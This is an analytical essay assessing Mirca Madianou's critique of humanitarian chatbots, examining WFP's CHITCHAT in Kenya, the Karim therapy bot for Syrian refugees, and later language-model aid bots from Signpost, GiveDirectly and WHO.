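# Mirca Madianou's critique of aid chatbots in "Nonhuman humanitarianism: when 'AI for good' can be harmful"

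## What the article asks and how Madianou studied it

*Nonhuman humanitarianism: when 'AI for good' can be harmful* (2021) is a journal article about humanitarian chatbots by Mirca Madianou, a media scholar at Goldsmiths, University of London. These programs answer or question aid recipients by text or voice on behalf of an aid agency, charity or company. Madianou argues that the chatbots converse poorly, give refugees little say over the aid they receive, and expose them to wrong information and misuse of their data. Agencies and technology firms still benefit from the chatbots, and in her view this renews relations of dependency that date from colonial rule.

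### Why aid agencies turned to chatbots

The aid sector lacks the money to help everyone who needs it. Madianou cites over 206 million people in need of humanitarian assistance in 2018. That figure has since grown to some 234 million, according to a UN estimate reported in Hürriyet Daily News' *UN appeals for $37 bln for humanitarian aid in 2027* (2026), and the UN plans to reach 148 million of them in 2027. Agencies compete for funding, and donors want savings and evidence of impact. A digital channel seems to offer both, since a program can answer many people at once and every exchange leaves a countable record.

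Aid staff were under pressure. In Jordan, UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, had 14 people in a call centre that handled thousands of calls a day, and Facebook paid for a small chatbot pilot to see whether a program could help. UNHCR later withdrew the bot because of legal, data-protection and other problems. Another aid organisation, Solidarités International, built a WhatsApp bot because its telephone hotline had too few lines and some users could not afford to call it, according to GSMA's *In conversation with Solidarités International*.

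It is doubtful that chatbots save much work. The non-profit The Engine Room interviewed 11 practitioners for *Chatbots in Humanitarian Contexts* (2023), a report from the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies (IFRC). Several described "double work", in which staff had to read transcripts to check that people had got an answer, then chase details the bot had failed to collect. One organisation abandoned its chatbot and went back to forms and surveys. Another reported savings after a long period of testing the bot and fitting it into its routines.

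Agencies also hoped that chatbots would help them fulfil a policy called accountability to affected people. "Affected people" is the sector's term for those whom a crisis has hit and whom aid should serve. The policy came out of reforms that followed criticism, dating from the 1990s, that agencies answered to nobody, least of all the people they served. The sector's failures around the Rwandan genocide gave this criticism weight. The Inter-Agency Standing Committee (IASC), where UN bodies and other large aid organisations agree on common policy, defines accountability to affected people as a commitment to use power responsibly: agencies should consider these people's views, explain themselves to them and let them judge what the agencies did. IASC (2017) later promised systems to "solicit, hear and act upon" what they say, and soliciting is by far the easiest of the three to automate.

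Practice has lagged behind the policy. The *Humanitarian Accountability Report 2022* combines checks from 2015 to 2021 on 95 organisations that were among the most willing to have their accountability measured. As a group, they met none of the nine commitments in the sector's own standard. A chatbot that could reply to refugees at any hour looked like a way to close some of that gap.

### The hotlines after Typhoon Haiyan

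Madianou had reason to be suspicious because she had studied an earlier technology that came with the same promise. Typhoon Haiyan struck the Philippines on 8 November 2013, killed more than 6,300 people and affected over 12 million. Mobile phones were very common, and aid agencies treated the recovery as an ideal opportunity to test their accountability policy. Most opened hotlines for text messages. Madianou, Ong and colleagues reported on ten months of fieldwork in the city of Tacloban and on a smaller island in *The appearance of accountability* (2016). They interviewed 101 people affected by the typhoon and 38 experts, most of them aid workers.

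Only nine of the 101 had used any of the agencies' feedback channels. Three of the nine got a small correction to their problem, four got only an acknowledgement, and two got no response.

Part of the trouble was that agencies had reduced accountability to feedback, and feedback to comments on projects they were already running. On the island, most of the help with livelihoods went to fishermen, and drivers of pedal-powered taxis got almost none. Dolores, a driver's wife whose roof was an old tarpaulin, texted a hotline to ask for help for the drivers too. She got an automatic reply. Four months later she was still hoping for a visit so that she could explain how the family had been borrowing to get by. Her message did not count as feedback because no existing project covered her household.

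An agency refused to give Gloria, in Tacloban, farming aid because her son worked abroad, and two appeals failed. She then texted the hotline to report a neighbour who was receiving aid without meeting the criteria, and the agency struck the neighbour off its list. The hotline worked for reporting someone else, but her actual grievance, that the agency had applied its rules unevenly and left her out, was harder to fit into a 160-character text message.

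Many people never complained. Madianou and colleagues explain this partly by *utang na loob*, a debt of gratitude owed to someone who has helped. One accountability officer said that 90 percent of the messages his agency received were thank-you notes, and the databases the researchers obtained supported this. In private, some residents told the researchers about humiliating relief distributions and selection criteria that had turned neighbours against each other. Some also feared that agencies would withdraw aid if they spoke up.

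Staff passed the messages that did arrive up the hierarchy. At one large agency, a team of four translated each text from the local dialect into Tagalog and then into English, removed the names, coded the content and entered it in a spreadsheet for the head office in Manila. The officers said that the Manila office would forward it to headquarters in Europe for use in new funding applications. The hotline thus contributed to an audit trail, the records that an agency gives its donors as evidence that a project works.

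The later article relies heavily on this last finding, which I would not call the best supported of the set if "supported" means traced to the end.

This claim rests on what officers at a few agencies said, and one of them admitted to having no idea what the national office did with the reports. The low use of the hotlines is better supported, since the researchers found very few other users in ten months among residents. Madianou and colleagues blamed the way agencies used text messaging, rather than text messaging itself, under a funding system that rewards reports to donors. They also acknowledged that others in the sector saw even the small corrections as progress compared with earlier emergencies.

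### From hotlines to chatbots

Madianou was already discussing apps for refugees when she presented this work at a conference in October 2016. In *Accountability in Digital Humanitarianism*, his notes on the talk, the media scholar Axel Bruns (2016) records that it began with I Sea, an app that purported to let the public search satellite images for migrant boats in distress, though the images were static.

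In 2019 she named the wider pattern technocolonialism, the way digital technology, aid structures and market forces together renew colonial relations of dependency. The term builds on "coloniality of power", the sociologist Aníbal Quijano's term for the dominance of Western knowledge and racial hierarchy that outlasted colonial rule. Her 2024 book of the same name also covers biometrics and big data, as Mesa Vélez (2025) notes in *Beyond Digital Solutionism*.

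The chatbot article began as a conference paper, *Non-human humanitarianism: when AI for good turns out to be bad* (Madianou, 2020), which covered both chatbots and models said to forecast epidemics or refugee movements. In it, Madianou remarked that text messages, or even leaflets, could have done some of the bots' work. By the time she submitted the article two months later, in December 2020, she had narrowed the subject to chatbots and softened "turns out to be bad" to "can be harmful". In the article's conclusion, she goes further and rejects the division of AI into good and bad, arguing that every form of AI shapes how people see the world and so could do harm.

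The chatbots in question were a long way from ChatGPT, which appeared a year and a half after the article. Humanitarian bots of the time were mostly scripted chatbots, meaning that they chose among answers written in advance. They differed in how they chose:

- A menu bot shows a set of buttons and returns the text behind whichever one the user presses.
- A keyword bot lets people type and looks for words on its list. IFRC gives the example of a bot that can handle "why?" and fails at "how come?". Slang, dialect and spelling mistakes cause the same trouble.
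- A bot with simple language recognition uses natural language processing, software that analyses ordinary sentences, to match a freely worded question to a stored answer.

A simpler bot is sometimes safer for people's data. Staff at two organisations told The Engine Room that they had deliberately chosen menu bots because people kept typing in more personal information than the service needed. Madianou complains both that the bots cannot hold a conversation and that they put refugees' data at risk, but fixing the first problem can worsen the second, because a bot that invites people to talk freely also collects more of what they say.

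### The questions, and the turn from ethics to power

Madianou treats chatbots as an example of "AI for good", the label for AI projects that their makers present as serving social aims, often the UN's development goals. She objects first to the word "good", because surveys of such projects find no agreement on what it means, and what helps one group may not help another. One survey she cites covers more than 1,000 projects from 2008 to 2020. Most were based in the United States, and US researchers ran the few that focused on Africa. She argues that a label that announces a benefit in advance makes it harder to ask who chose the aim and what the company gains.

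Her overall question is whether humanitarian chatbots can help to challenge global inequalities. Madianou divides it into five:

- Can the bots hold a conversation, as the word "intelligence" implies?
- Do they improve communication with affected people and accountability to them?
- Do they cause harm?
- Who benefits?
- Do they revive the colonial legacies of aid and of technology?

Most of the evidence on the first two comes from the World Food Programme's bot for refugee camps in Kenya. Karim, a therapy chatbot for Syrian refugees in Lebanon, matters more for the later ones. There, Madianou also uses the anthropologist Alfred Gell's idea of the "enchantment of technology" to explain how even a weak bot can raise its owner's standing.

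Madianou describes her approach as a shift from questions of ethics to questions of power. An ethical review of a chatbot might check whether it stores data safely, gives correct information and makes clear that it is a machine. Developers can fix these failures. Questions of power concern who decided that refugees needed a chatbot, who designed it and where, and who profits from the trial. Even if a chatbot passed the ethical review, an agency in London or New York could still be deciding what a refugee in Kenya may ask about.

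The shift brings in matters that a checklist would miss, but it has a drawback. Madianou holds from the start that an asymmetry between mostly Western "saviours" and suffering others, typically former colonial subjects, lies "at the heart of every humanitarian intervention". If that is a premise, it partly answers the fifth question before she examines any chatbot. The cases can still show how a given bot adds to the inequality, and whether a different design or owner would reduce it. She mentions projects that involve community members in the design but examines none of them closely.

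### Interviews, events and the bots themselves

The evidence comes from a larger study of digital innovation in aid. Between July 2016 and June 2020 Madianou conducted 45 interviews with humanitarian officers, donors, entrepreneurs, business representatives, digital developers, government representatives, consultants and volunteers. She chose interviewees for their expertise and sought people at different levels of their organisations. Most interviews lasted 60 to 90 minutes, and they took place online or in London, Cambridge, Athens, New York and Washington. She also took notes at 12 industry events and hackathons (short contests in which programmers build a prototype), read policy documents, blogs and the bots' own documentation, and tried the bots that were open to the public.

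These methods suit some of the five questions better than others. People who commission and build chatbots are good sources on why agencies want them, and their doubts are credible because they go against their own sector's enthusiasm. Anyone can check a public bot's replies by typing in questions. Attending hackathons is a sound way to find out who does and doesn't attend.

The seven groups do not include refugees, so the article has no first-hand testimony from the people the bots were meant to serve. Not all of the 45 interviews dealt directly with chatbots, and because Madianou reports them in aggregate to protect the speakers, readers cannot tell how many people made a given criticism. She did not measure the bots' effects on users and says she did not aim to evaluate particular apps systematically. Her material therefore cannot establish how often a bot misled someone, or whether refugees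 would have fared better with a leaflet or a crowded telephone line.

For the recipients' side, she relies on the Haiyan research, which concerned text messages in the Philippines. The comparison is reasonable up to a point, since chatbots also favour short messages and handle only the topics that an agency has chosen. But the text hotlines mainly gathered comments for staff to process later, whereas many chatbots are meant to give out information immediately, and a person who wants to know the date of the next food distribution may be content with a correct automatic answer. Madianou makes her inference conditional, saying that chatbots will offer only an illusion of accountability if they turn out to be as one-sided as the hotlines were.

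## The World Food Programme's chatbot in Kenya and the claim about accountability

Madianou's main evidence about accountability comes from a chatbot that the World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food-aid agency, tested in two refugee settlements in Kenya. WFP had already been building chatbots for several years, and Madianou conflates some of the versions.

### From a survey bot to CHITCHAT

WFP already surveyed people about their food supplies by text message and telephone. In 2016 it asked InSTEDD, a technology non-profit, for a bot that would run the same surveys and let people look up local food prices. InSTEDD suggested building the first version on the messaging app Telegram. *Food Bot and the AIDA Chatbot Builder* (2018), a case study commissioned by the Digital Impact Alliance, reports that refugees who tried the bot at a migrant centre in Rome asked for less jargon and tolerance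 of misspellings. They also asked for a different app, because few people in their home countries used Telegram.

WFP moved the bot to Facebook Messenger and tested it in Haiti, Kenya and Nigeria in 2017. Many displaced people in Kenya and Nigeria used a lighter version of Messenger to save data, and it did not show the answer buttons. Haitian users wrote to the bot as if it were a person and quickly got stuck. WFP decided that one bot could not suit every country, and InSTEDD began work on AIDA, a tool that would let country offices make their own bots without programming.

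Young displaced Nigerians mostly wanted a bot to give them information about WFP's programmes, while young refugees in Kenya and WFP's Kenya office wanted one that gave refugees a direct line to WFP for feedback and complaints. The Kenyan pilot bot made with AIDA did collect complaints, according to Manas, one of its developers, and it ran alongside hotlines and help desks.

WFP put CHITCHAT, a later chatbot, on a lightweight website instead of Facebook and tested it in Kakuma, a camp that dates from 1992, and in Kalobeyei, a nearby settlement for newer arrivals. People could type questions in their own words, but the chatbot was still scripted.

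Madianou writes that poor access hampered this pilot. In Kakuma, 90 percent of households had a phone, compared with fewer than 20 percent in Kalobeyei, where charging was expensive and newcomers lacked the identity papers needed for a Kenyan SIM card. She takes these figures from DIAL, which was describing tests of the earlier Facebook bot. They are also rough estimates. In ICTworks' *How Can Chatbots Help Us Respond to Humanitarian Crises?* (2017), three WFP employees write that focus group participants told them nine in ten households in Kakuma had a phone, and one or two in ten in Kalobeyei.

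The contrast is large enough that the estimates need not be exact. Moving a bot from Facebook to a website doesn't help a household without a phone. The WFP employees hoped that young people would pass on the bot's messages by word of mouth, which could work for announcing a distribution date but is a poor way to make a complaint.

When Madianou wrote, WFP's newest chatbot was Agrochatea, which gave wholesale crop prices in Peru. She wonders whether anyone had asked for it, since the researchers Burrell and Oreglia had found no evidence that people in China or Uganda used their phones to check market prices, but she leaves the question open for Peru.

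### Ten sessions with the bot

Madianou tried CHITCHAT ten times between February and December 2020. Most sessions ended after one or two questions. Whenever she asked something complex, such as why people in Kakuma and Kalobeyei received different amounts of cash, the bot replied with "Sorry I don't understand that" and went back to the start.

Her longest session was on 2 December. She chose Bamba Chakula ("get your food" in Kiswahili), WFP's monthly cash programme in the camps, and the bot gave 27 May as the date of the next payment. She then typed "how much will I receive?" This time the bot recognised the question, asked where she lived and how many people were in her household, and gave the right kind of answer, 400 Kenyan shillings per person in Kakuma. The bot failed again on her next question, about the unequal amounts.

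That failure is good evidence of a design limit. A refugee with relatives in the other settlement might well ask that question, and WFP's testers had met the same kind of breakdown in Haiti three years earlier. But better software would not have been enough, because a bot can explain unequal payments only if the agency has written down a reason and is willing to give it. Many cash programmes do not disclose even how they decide who qualifies, as Aiken (2026) notes in the registration of a trial in Rwanda, *The impact of eligibility explanations on satisfaction with cash transfer programs*. The trial gives people explanations in varying detail, by phone call or text message, to see whether they then find the programme fairer.

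The wrong date was probably more than six months old, most likely because nobody was updating the pilot any more. Madianou does not report how many refugees still used CHITCHAT by then or whether WFP still advertised it, and she identifies nobody who acted on the date. One outdated answer from a trial that may have been abandoned does not show how often WFP's bots misled people.

The outdated answer does show that WFP left a public service running with wrong information about when people would get money for food. The bot called the payment "next" and gave no year, so a refugee could not have told that the answer was old. Pilots are prone to this kind of neglect. Practitioners interviewed for the IFRC report found it harder to raise money for maintaining a bot than for launching one, and they struggled to keep answers accurate when conditions changed quickly.

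### The argument about accountability

Madianou's argument starts from the sector's narrow idea of feedback. As the typhoon research found, agencies mostly collect comments on projects they already run. A chatbot's menu builds in that limit. The menu she saw on 2 December offered general food distributions, WFP programmes, Bamba Chakula and the chatbot project itself. It had no entry for complaints, although young refugees and the Kenya office had wanted complaints included in 2017. Madianou does not draw this comparison, but it supports her case better than the question about unequal payments does.

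Madianou then argues that people who write to a bot get no real reply. An aid worker told her that agencies constantly receive information that "doesn't fit neatly into buckets", such as reports of political violence sent to a project that has to stay neutral. A staff member who reads such a message has to decide what to do with it, whereas CHITCHAT restarted the conversation. Madianou calls automation "a technology of distancing" because it separates people from the consequences of their actions.

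Meanwhile, the agency keeps the data and can add a bot's records to the audit trail that justifies its next grant. One interviewee called chatbots and feedback apps "sucking apps" because "they suck from communities". The link to funding is the weakest step in the argument, since Madianou gives no example of WFP sending chatbot data to a donor and relies on what aid workers in the Philippines said about hotlines. DIAL's account of how WFP planned to evaluate its bots offers some indirect support. WFP would count contacts, measure how many users stayed or left, and ask about satisfaction, and a bot could do well on all of these measures even if no complaint led to a change.

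Madianou's charge of "an illusion of accountability" holds only if the chatbots are as one-sided as the hotlines were. Whether the Kenyan bots are that one-sided depends largely on what WFP did with the complaints it collected, and neither Madianou nor DIAL reports this.

She also asks who is responsible when a bot gives out-of-date information. For a scripted chatbot, it seems fairly clear that WFP is responsible, because it published the date under its own name and failed to change it. But a refugee who missed a payment would have had difficulty holding WFP to account. The December session offered no way to reach staff. One of Madianou's interviewees insisted that a human must be able to step in, but doubted that agencies would pay for this when they had adopted the bots to save money.

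### Facebook and the bot that UNHCR dropped

Running an aid service on Facebook Messenger creates a separate risk. WFP had no formal partnership with Facebook for its AIDA bots, so Madianou argues that it had no control over how the company protected users' messages or metadata. Metadata, the records of who contacted whom and when, can reveal that someone is a refugee or depends on aid, even if nobody reads the messages. In WFP's tests, staff and users agreed that the bot was the wrong place for sensitive questions.

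Madianou suggests that privacy worries may have contributed to the move to a website, although WFP did not say so. The drawback was that people already used Facebook and had to be persuaded to use the website instead. WFP also encouraged people to reach its lightweight sites through Free Basics, Facebook's programme of free access to selected services, so Facebook was still involved.

Other agencies faced the same choice. Some practitioners in the IFRC report chose WhatsApp because it encrypts messages by default, while others avoided it because Meta, Facebook's parent company, owns it. Several knowingly used less secure apps because those were the ones people had. Some international organisations have legal immunities that help them refuse governments' requests for data, but these immunities do not cover outside software.

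The bot that UNHCR tested for Jordan is often a better example than CHITCHAT of what can go wrong, because the agency explained why it stopped. Facebook funded the bot, and a subcontractor helped build it, using scripts from UNHCR's call centre, to answer frequently asked questions. Testers found that it offered little more than an ordinary website. They wanted features that mattered more for refugee protection, such as a way to flag danger and a confidential handover to staff. UNHCR dropped the bot because of these faults and the legal and data-protection problems.

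This supports Madianou's concerns about data and about projects that begin with a technology company's offer. It also shows that an agency found the problems before refugees had to rely on the bot. When UNHCR set up a WhatsApp service in 2020, it assessed data protection in each country operation that used it. Such assessments can reduce the risk of a leak, but they do not give refugees any say in whether the agency uses WhatsApp.

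### What practitioners found by 2023

The IFRC report supports much of Madianou's account and cites her article. Besides the "double work" of checking transcripts, practitioners described a mismatch between what bots offered and what people needed. One organisation set up a bot to counter false information about COVID-19 and received requests for food. At another, people used the bot to report dangerous situations, which it could not handle. A communications expert estimated that only about a third of users clearly understood that they were writing to a program.

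The practitioners were more hopeful about bots linked to staff. Such a bot could give out basic information, sort requests and send people to the right service or person. One team ran a radio phone-in alongside its chatbot and found that each improved the other. If a food bot were linked to staff, it would pass a message about violence to someone able to respond.

On this evidence, Madianou's criticism applies more strongly to bots that replace a human channel than to those that add to one. The Kenyan pilot was designed as an addition. But the report's 11 interviewees and five survey respondents came mostly from organisations that run or build chatbots, and they cannot speak for the people who use them. The Engine Room itself recommended finding out whether communities want to use an automated system. It also warned against treating feedback from a bot as representative, since those most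 in need often have no access to one.

### Language-model chatbots for aid recipients

A current language-model chatbot can handle the question that CHITCHAT could not. It can recognise that someone is asking about unfair treatment, ask which settlement they live in, and explain the policy in plain words if the agency has supplied the explanation. It can also cope with slang, spelling mistakes and long messages, at least in the languages it handles well.

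The International Rescue Committee (IRC), a refugee aid organisation, has documented its work on such a system in some detail. Its Signpost project has given displaced people information through websites and social media since 2015 and now operates in nearly 30 countries, according to the IRC. In an example from The Star's *AI could help scale humanitarian responses* (2024), a woman travelling from El Salvador through Mexico with her son asks the new bot for shelter and services for the child, and it lists organisations near her.

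The system searches Signpost's own library for relevant articles and passes them to a language model, which uses them to compose an answer. In the first pilot, this answer was only a suggestion to a moderator, the staff member who handles the conversation, and people evaluated every answer.

Signpost set four standards for the evaluation. An answer should be sensitive to trauma, fit the person's needs, avoid harm and be honest about what the bot can do. Staff responsible for protecting vulnerable people added the honesty standard after they noticed the bot giving orders in an authoritative tone. The bot should also refer someone to an expert when a case meets set criteria. The team considered making accuracy a separate standard but left it out, partly because they thought the other four already covered some of it. A kind, clear reply with the wrong payment date would not obviously fail any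 of the four, although Signpost's original specification required accurate and verified information.

Signpost's plan for 2025 set out how it would decide whether the model should answer people directly. It would classify possible harms, study where past answers had failed, and set rules for when the model should leave a question to a moderator. Signpost would then use a "go/no-go" test to decide whether direct answers were safe enough. It also aimed to cut the human time spent on evaluation by 80 percent. Neither the plan nor the quality standards include an error rate, so an outsider cannot judge how much checking the bot still needs.

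Figures on reach also do not measure whether people got a correct answer. For example, ICTworks' *Harnessing AI for Humanitarian Impact* (2026) credits Signpost AI with 1.9 million users.

A pilot in Rwanda went further and let the model answer recipients directly. GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to people in poverty, offered a ChatGPT-powered bot on WhatsApp alongside transfers of about $1,000. Between November 2025 and April 2026, 832 people sent it 21,169 messages, voice notes, photos and menu choices, according to GiveDirectly's *The robots work at night* (2026). They asked about livestock, marriage and sick children as well as the cash programme. One person asked, "When will the support reach us? Since our neighbors have received it?"

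GiveDirectly instructed the bot to send people to its call centre when they raise dangerous topics. Staff there also monitor conversations for signs of danger and can contact the person directly. GiveDirectly tested difficult cases before the launch but gives no error rate. It acknowledges that the models work unevenly in Kinyarwanda, that voice features are often unreliable, and that the models know more about the capital than about villages. It plans to compare cash alone with cash plus the chatbot, and says it will not expand the service unless the bot improves people's economic outcomes.

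### Which objections survive

Madianou's complaint that humanitarian chatbots cannot hold a conversation no longer applies to the best systems. Her worry about distance also needs qualifying. GiveDirectly reports that people in close-knit villages trusted the bot partly because it was not human and would not judge them. Recipients may have been reluctant to criticise an organisation that had just given them $1,000, much as gratitude kept people quiet after the typhoon. But they were free to ignore the bot, and used it about 25 times each on average.

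The risk of misinformation remains. If the library still holds last May's payment date, a language model can repeat it in fluent, reassuring sentences, and it can also make up a date that appears nowhere. Human staff make mistakes too, and Signpost wanted the AI partly because its moderators knew only some of the library and might cite old information. That makes a published comparison of the AI's and the moderators' error rates more useful.

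The data problem has probably grown, because people tell a bot more when it can discuss a marriage or a child's illness. GiveDirectly admits to a tension between the privacy users value and its staff's review of their conversations. It tells recipients about the review when they enrol and anonymises data before analysis. Signpost's plan for 2025 listed basic data-protection standards as a task that was zero percent complete.

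Better language skills do less to answer Madianou's objection about accountability than her other objections. A chatbot could now give a sensible reply to the Rwandan who asked when support would come, since the neighbours already had theirs. For the agency to be accountable, someone would also have to check whether the household had been left out by mistake, and be able to correct the mistake. People can reach a human through GiveDirectly's call centre, but the trials GiveDirectly plans measure whether the bot makes people better off, not whether their complaints change the programme.

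That human route costs money, and agencies have less of it. Aid may have fallen by more than 23 percent in 2025, according to the IRC (2026). The IRC had found that personal help from its staff made Signpost effective but was hard to expand, and it gives this as its reason for exploring AI. A shortage of money makes a chatbot attractive, but it also makes it tempting to cut the staff who check the chatbot's answers and take over when it fails.

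## The therapy chatbot Karim and the claims about care and testing

Cutting staff is more serious when people write to a chatbot about trauma. Madianou opens her article with Karim, a chatbot that the Silicon Valley start-up X2AI launched in March 2016 to offer psychological support in Arabic to Syrian refugees in Lebanon. She uses it to argue that a program is a poor substitute for human care, and that companies benefit from testing products on refugees.

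### What X2AI tried in Lebanon

Refugees could write to Karim by SMS or Facebook Messenger. The program analysed their messages for signs of how they felt, then sent a fitting response or question. According to Silicon Republic's *AI now providing psychological support for Syrian refugees* (2016), which draws on a *Guardian* report, X2AI was cautiously testing Karim as a friendly presence, with therapy as the eventual goal. Eugene Bann, a co-founder, said Karim would start with superficial topics, such as favourite films, and work towards slightly more personal questions.

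The pilot reportedly reached 60 Syrians, "mostly men and boys", a detail Madianou takes from the *New Yorker*. Lebanon had more than a million Syrian refugees. X2AI's partners were Field Innovation Team, a non-profit that uses technology in disaster recovery, and Singularity University, a Silicon Valley business incubator and consultancy.

The press coverage quotes one user, Ahmad, a 33-year-old refugee, who said he felt he "was talking to a real person". He also said that psychology carries a stigma in Syria, so people in distress might prefer to talk to something that was not human.

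The company's charitable arm, X2 Foundation, now describes Karim in the past tense. It says that refugees and aid workers received free emotional support, relaxation techniques and exercises based on cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to change unhelpful thoughts and habits. It doesn't say how many people used Karim or report any results, though it does give figures for other projects. In a study at a Nigerian psychiatric hospital, it reports that depression symptoms fell by 81 percent among patients who used Tess, the company's main chatbot, and by 11 percent among those who did not. The lack of similar figures for Karim suggests that X2AI either measured little in Lebanon or found few results worth advertising. There is no good evidence that Karim helped or hurt its users.

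### Culture, distance and the missing therapists

Madianou's description of automation as a "technology of distancing" applies more strongly to Karim than to a bot that gives out payment dates, because in therapy the conversation is the service. She argues that people express emotions such as shame differently across cultures, and that gender, sexuality and class also matter. Understanding these differences takes more than translating a script into Arabic. It requires long immersion in the local culture, or local therapists who can step in when the program misses something.

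Madianou's account of what therapy needs is reasonable, but she argues from general principles. She reports no conversation with Karim and no case in which it misread a Syrian user, and she doesn't describe how X2AI wrote or adapted the Arabic dialogue. Her point about gender has some support, because the pilot was mostly on men and boys and could reveal little about how the bot would serve women.

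More specifically, she charges that X2AI gave refugees less than it gave Americans. She calls Karim a "pared down" version of Tess and says that Tess supplemented the work of therapists, while Karim came without any. She asks why users in the United States need trained therapists alongside the chatbot when refugees from a war do not.

Silicon Republic also described Karim as less developed than Tess, which supports the first half of the comparison. But simplifying a chatbot can be a precaution, since one that chats about films is less likely to do harm than one that attempts trauma therapy without supervision. If Karim mostly chatted about films, the fault lay partly in presenting it as psychotherapy.

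The evidence about therapists is thinner. Madianou relies on the company's own website for Tess, and she gives no source for the absence of therapists in Lebanon. In March 2016 Tess was itself still in development, and the plan was to connect people at risk of self-harm or suicide to a counsellor.

X2 Foundation's descriptions of its later work allow a partial check of Madianou's account. After flooding in Houston, trauma centres and social workers handed out cards with Tess's number, and the bot referred people to counsellors. After the shooting in Parkland, Florida, Tess held conversations with 640 people within two hours and referred people to crisis services. The description of Karim mentions no referrals, which fits Madianou's account. But X2AI found the Parkland users through a social media campaign, so they had a referral to existing services but no therapist behind the chatbot in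 any strong sense. Lebanon had far fewer such services, which was the reason for offering Karim there. X2AI could still have paid for an Arabic-speaking counsellor to be on call for 60 people.

According to a review of CBT chatbots, *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*, students who used Tess for two to four weeks reported less depression and anxiety. That result is little evidence of how well Karim worked, because Karim was a simpler bot in another language, used by people who had fled a war.

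### Refugees as test users

Madianou compares the Lebanese pilot with clinical trials that drug companies have moved to former colonies, the subject of a book by the anthropologist Adriana Petryna. In both cases, she argues, people with few alternatives bear the risk of an unproven product, while a company elsewhere benefits. She says the company learns how to improve its design and gets attention that it can turn into profit.

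The *New Yorker*, the *Guardian*, Reuters and *Business Insider* all covered Karim, and X2AI made use of the coverage. In *The X2AI Team*, a profile on the lending website Zidisha, the team mentions its free support for Syrian refugees and refers readers to the *New Yorker* for more. X2 Foundation still lists Syrian refugees first among the people it says it gave access to care "for the first time in their lives". One of Madianou's interviewees in the aid sector described such projects as "essentially advertising for companies".

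Madianou infers that X2AI profited from Karim. She does not identify a customer or investor who came to the company because of the chatbot, or show that the company used the Lebanese conversations to improve Tess. X2AI probably learned something from the pilot, but a reduced Arabic version of Tess may have taught it little that it could sell to American clients.

The parallel with clinical trials also needs care. In a properly run trial, an ethics committee approves the study, participants consent, and researchers record harms and publish the results even if they are unfavorable. Neither Madianou nor X2 Foundation describes any of this for Karim. The phrase "men and boys" implies that some users were minors, which makes the question of consent more pressing. Karim resembles an offshore trial in where the risk fell, but on the available record it lacked most of these protections and its results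 were never published.

The users' privacy was also uncertain. People may tell a therapy bot things they would hide from their families, and X2AI, like WFP, had no formal agreement with Facebook.

In her 2024 book, *Technocolonialism*, Madianou develops the testing argument into a concept she calls surreptitious experimentation. According to a review in the magazine Bot Populi, the term refers to companies and agencies testing digital technologies, particularly biometrics and AI, on vulnerable people without consent, transparency or oversight. Madianou traces the practice to colonial medicine. She objects to experiments between unequal parties, not to scientific experiments in general. She adds that once a technology becomes part of the infrastructure for delivering aid, people may not know that a pilot is under way, and they could not opt out if they did.

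The concept fits some of her other cases better than it fits Karim. At Za'atari, a refugee camp in Jordan, WFP used biometrics and blockchain, a shared digital ledger, to deliver aid through a supermarket. Refugees who object to that system still have to buy food, whereas anyone who disliked Karim could stop texting. X2AI also announced the project to the world's press, so it was hardly secret, although the people taking part may have learned less about the test than readers of the *New Yorker* did. Whether Karim was surreptitious depends on what X2AI told its 60 users, which is not on record.

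### When the alternative is no care

One reply to Madianou is that most refugees in Lebanon were not choosing between Karim and a therapist. If the alternative was no help, a limited chatbot might still have been an improvement. Ahmad's remark about stigma also supports this reply, since some people would avoid a therapist even if one were available.

In *De-humanizing Care*, the anthropologist Valerie Black (2023) distinguishes "de-humanizing" care, which is given by nonhuman caregivers, from dehumanising care, which treats the person receiving it as less than human. She did most of her fieldwork between 2018 and 2020 at an unnamed Silicon Valley start-up that makes therapeutic chatbots. Black explores the possibility that the first kind of care need not lead to the second, and argues that the ambiguity of people's bonds with the bots can be a means of good care.

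Nobody Black worked with thought the bots were better than human therapists. Psychologists wrote and evaluated the dialogue, but they monitored only some aspects of the exchanges, because monitoring every conversation would have defeated the purpose of using a bot, which was partly to offer support at low cost and at any hour. Professional backing for a therapy chatbot can therefore involve much less oversight than a therapist following each user. Black also has reservations, as she finds that surveillance and neglect in mental health care can reinforce each other.

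Her distinction weakens the idea that automated care is degrading in itself, but it doesn't settle whether a particular bot is good enough. Where care is scarce, almost any product can be excused if it is always compared with no care at all. But a bad chatbot could put someone off seeking help later, or respond poorly to a person in danger.

There were also alternatives to Karim besides offering no help. Health organisations train people who are not mental health specialists to deliver short psychological programmes. In a trial cited by Dardas, de Graaff and colleagues (2026) in *System-Level Tensions in Scaling Digital Mental Health*, a group programme of this kind reduced depressive symptoms among Syrian refugees in a camp in Jordan. Such programmes are hard to expand because they need regular supervision and lose workers to turnover. But they show that people can still provide psychological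 support where therapists are scarce.

A bot can also lead people to human help. Airbel Impact Lab's *Yalla Nihki* describes a pilot in Jordan of a bot that encourages people to seek support rather than trying to replace it. By some reports, 95 percent of people in Jordan who need mental health services have never received them.

### A controlled trial in Jordan

The best evidence from a comparable setting comes from Jordan, which, like Lebanon, is an Arabic-speaking neighbour of Syria with many refugees and little specialist care. It concerns STARS, a scripted chatbot that the World Health Organization (WHO) developed for distressed young people and that is known locally as Salam. Users read short messages and choose among set replies. Keyan and colleagues (2025) explain in *The development of a World Health Organization transdiagnostic chatbot intervention* that this gives users a feeling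 of choice, although they all end up with the same content.

That content consists of ten lessons of 20 to 25 minutes. They teach people to breathe slowly, plan enjoyable or useful activities, solve problems and question harsh thoughts about themselves. Each participant also gets five weekly phone calls of about 15 minutes from a trained helper who is not a therapist. The helper offers encouragement, clarifies the lessons and helps the participant apply the skills.

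WHO began with a test about the size of Karim's. In *Evaluation of a Guided Chatbot Intervention for Young People in Jordan*, De Graaff and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 60 young people to either STARS or a web page with basic information, to find out whether the programme and the study procedures would work. Few participants kept up with the calls as intended, so they recommended better training and supervision before the full trial. Madianou criticises X2AI for treating a pilot of 60 people as a step towards a population of a million, but a small first test is normal. WHO published what it learned from its own pilot and ran a larger trial before any release.

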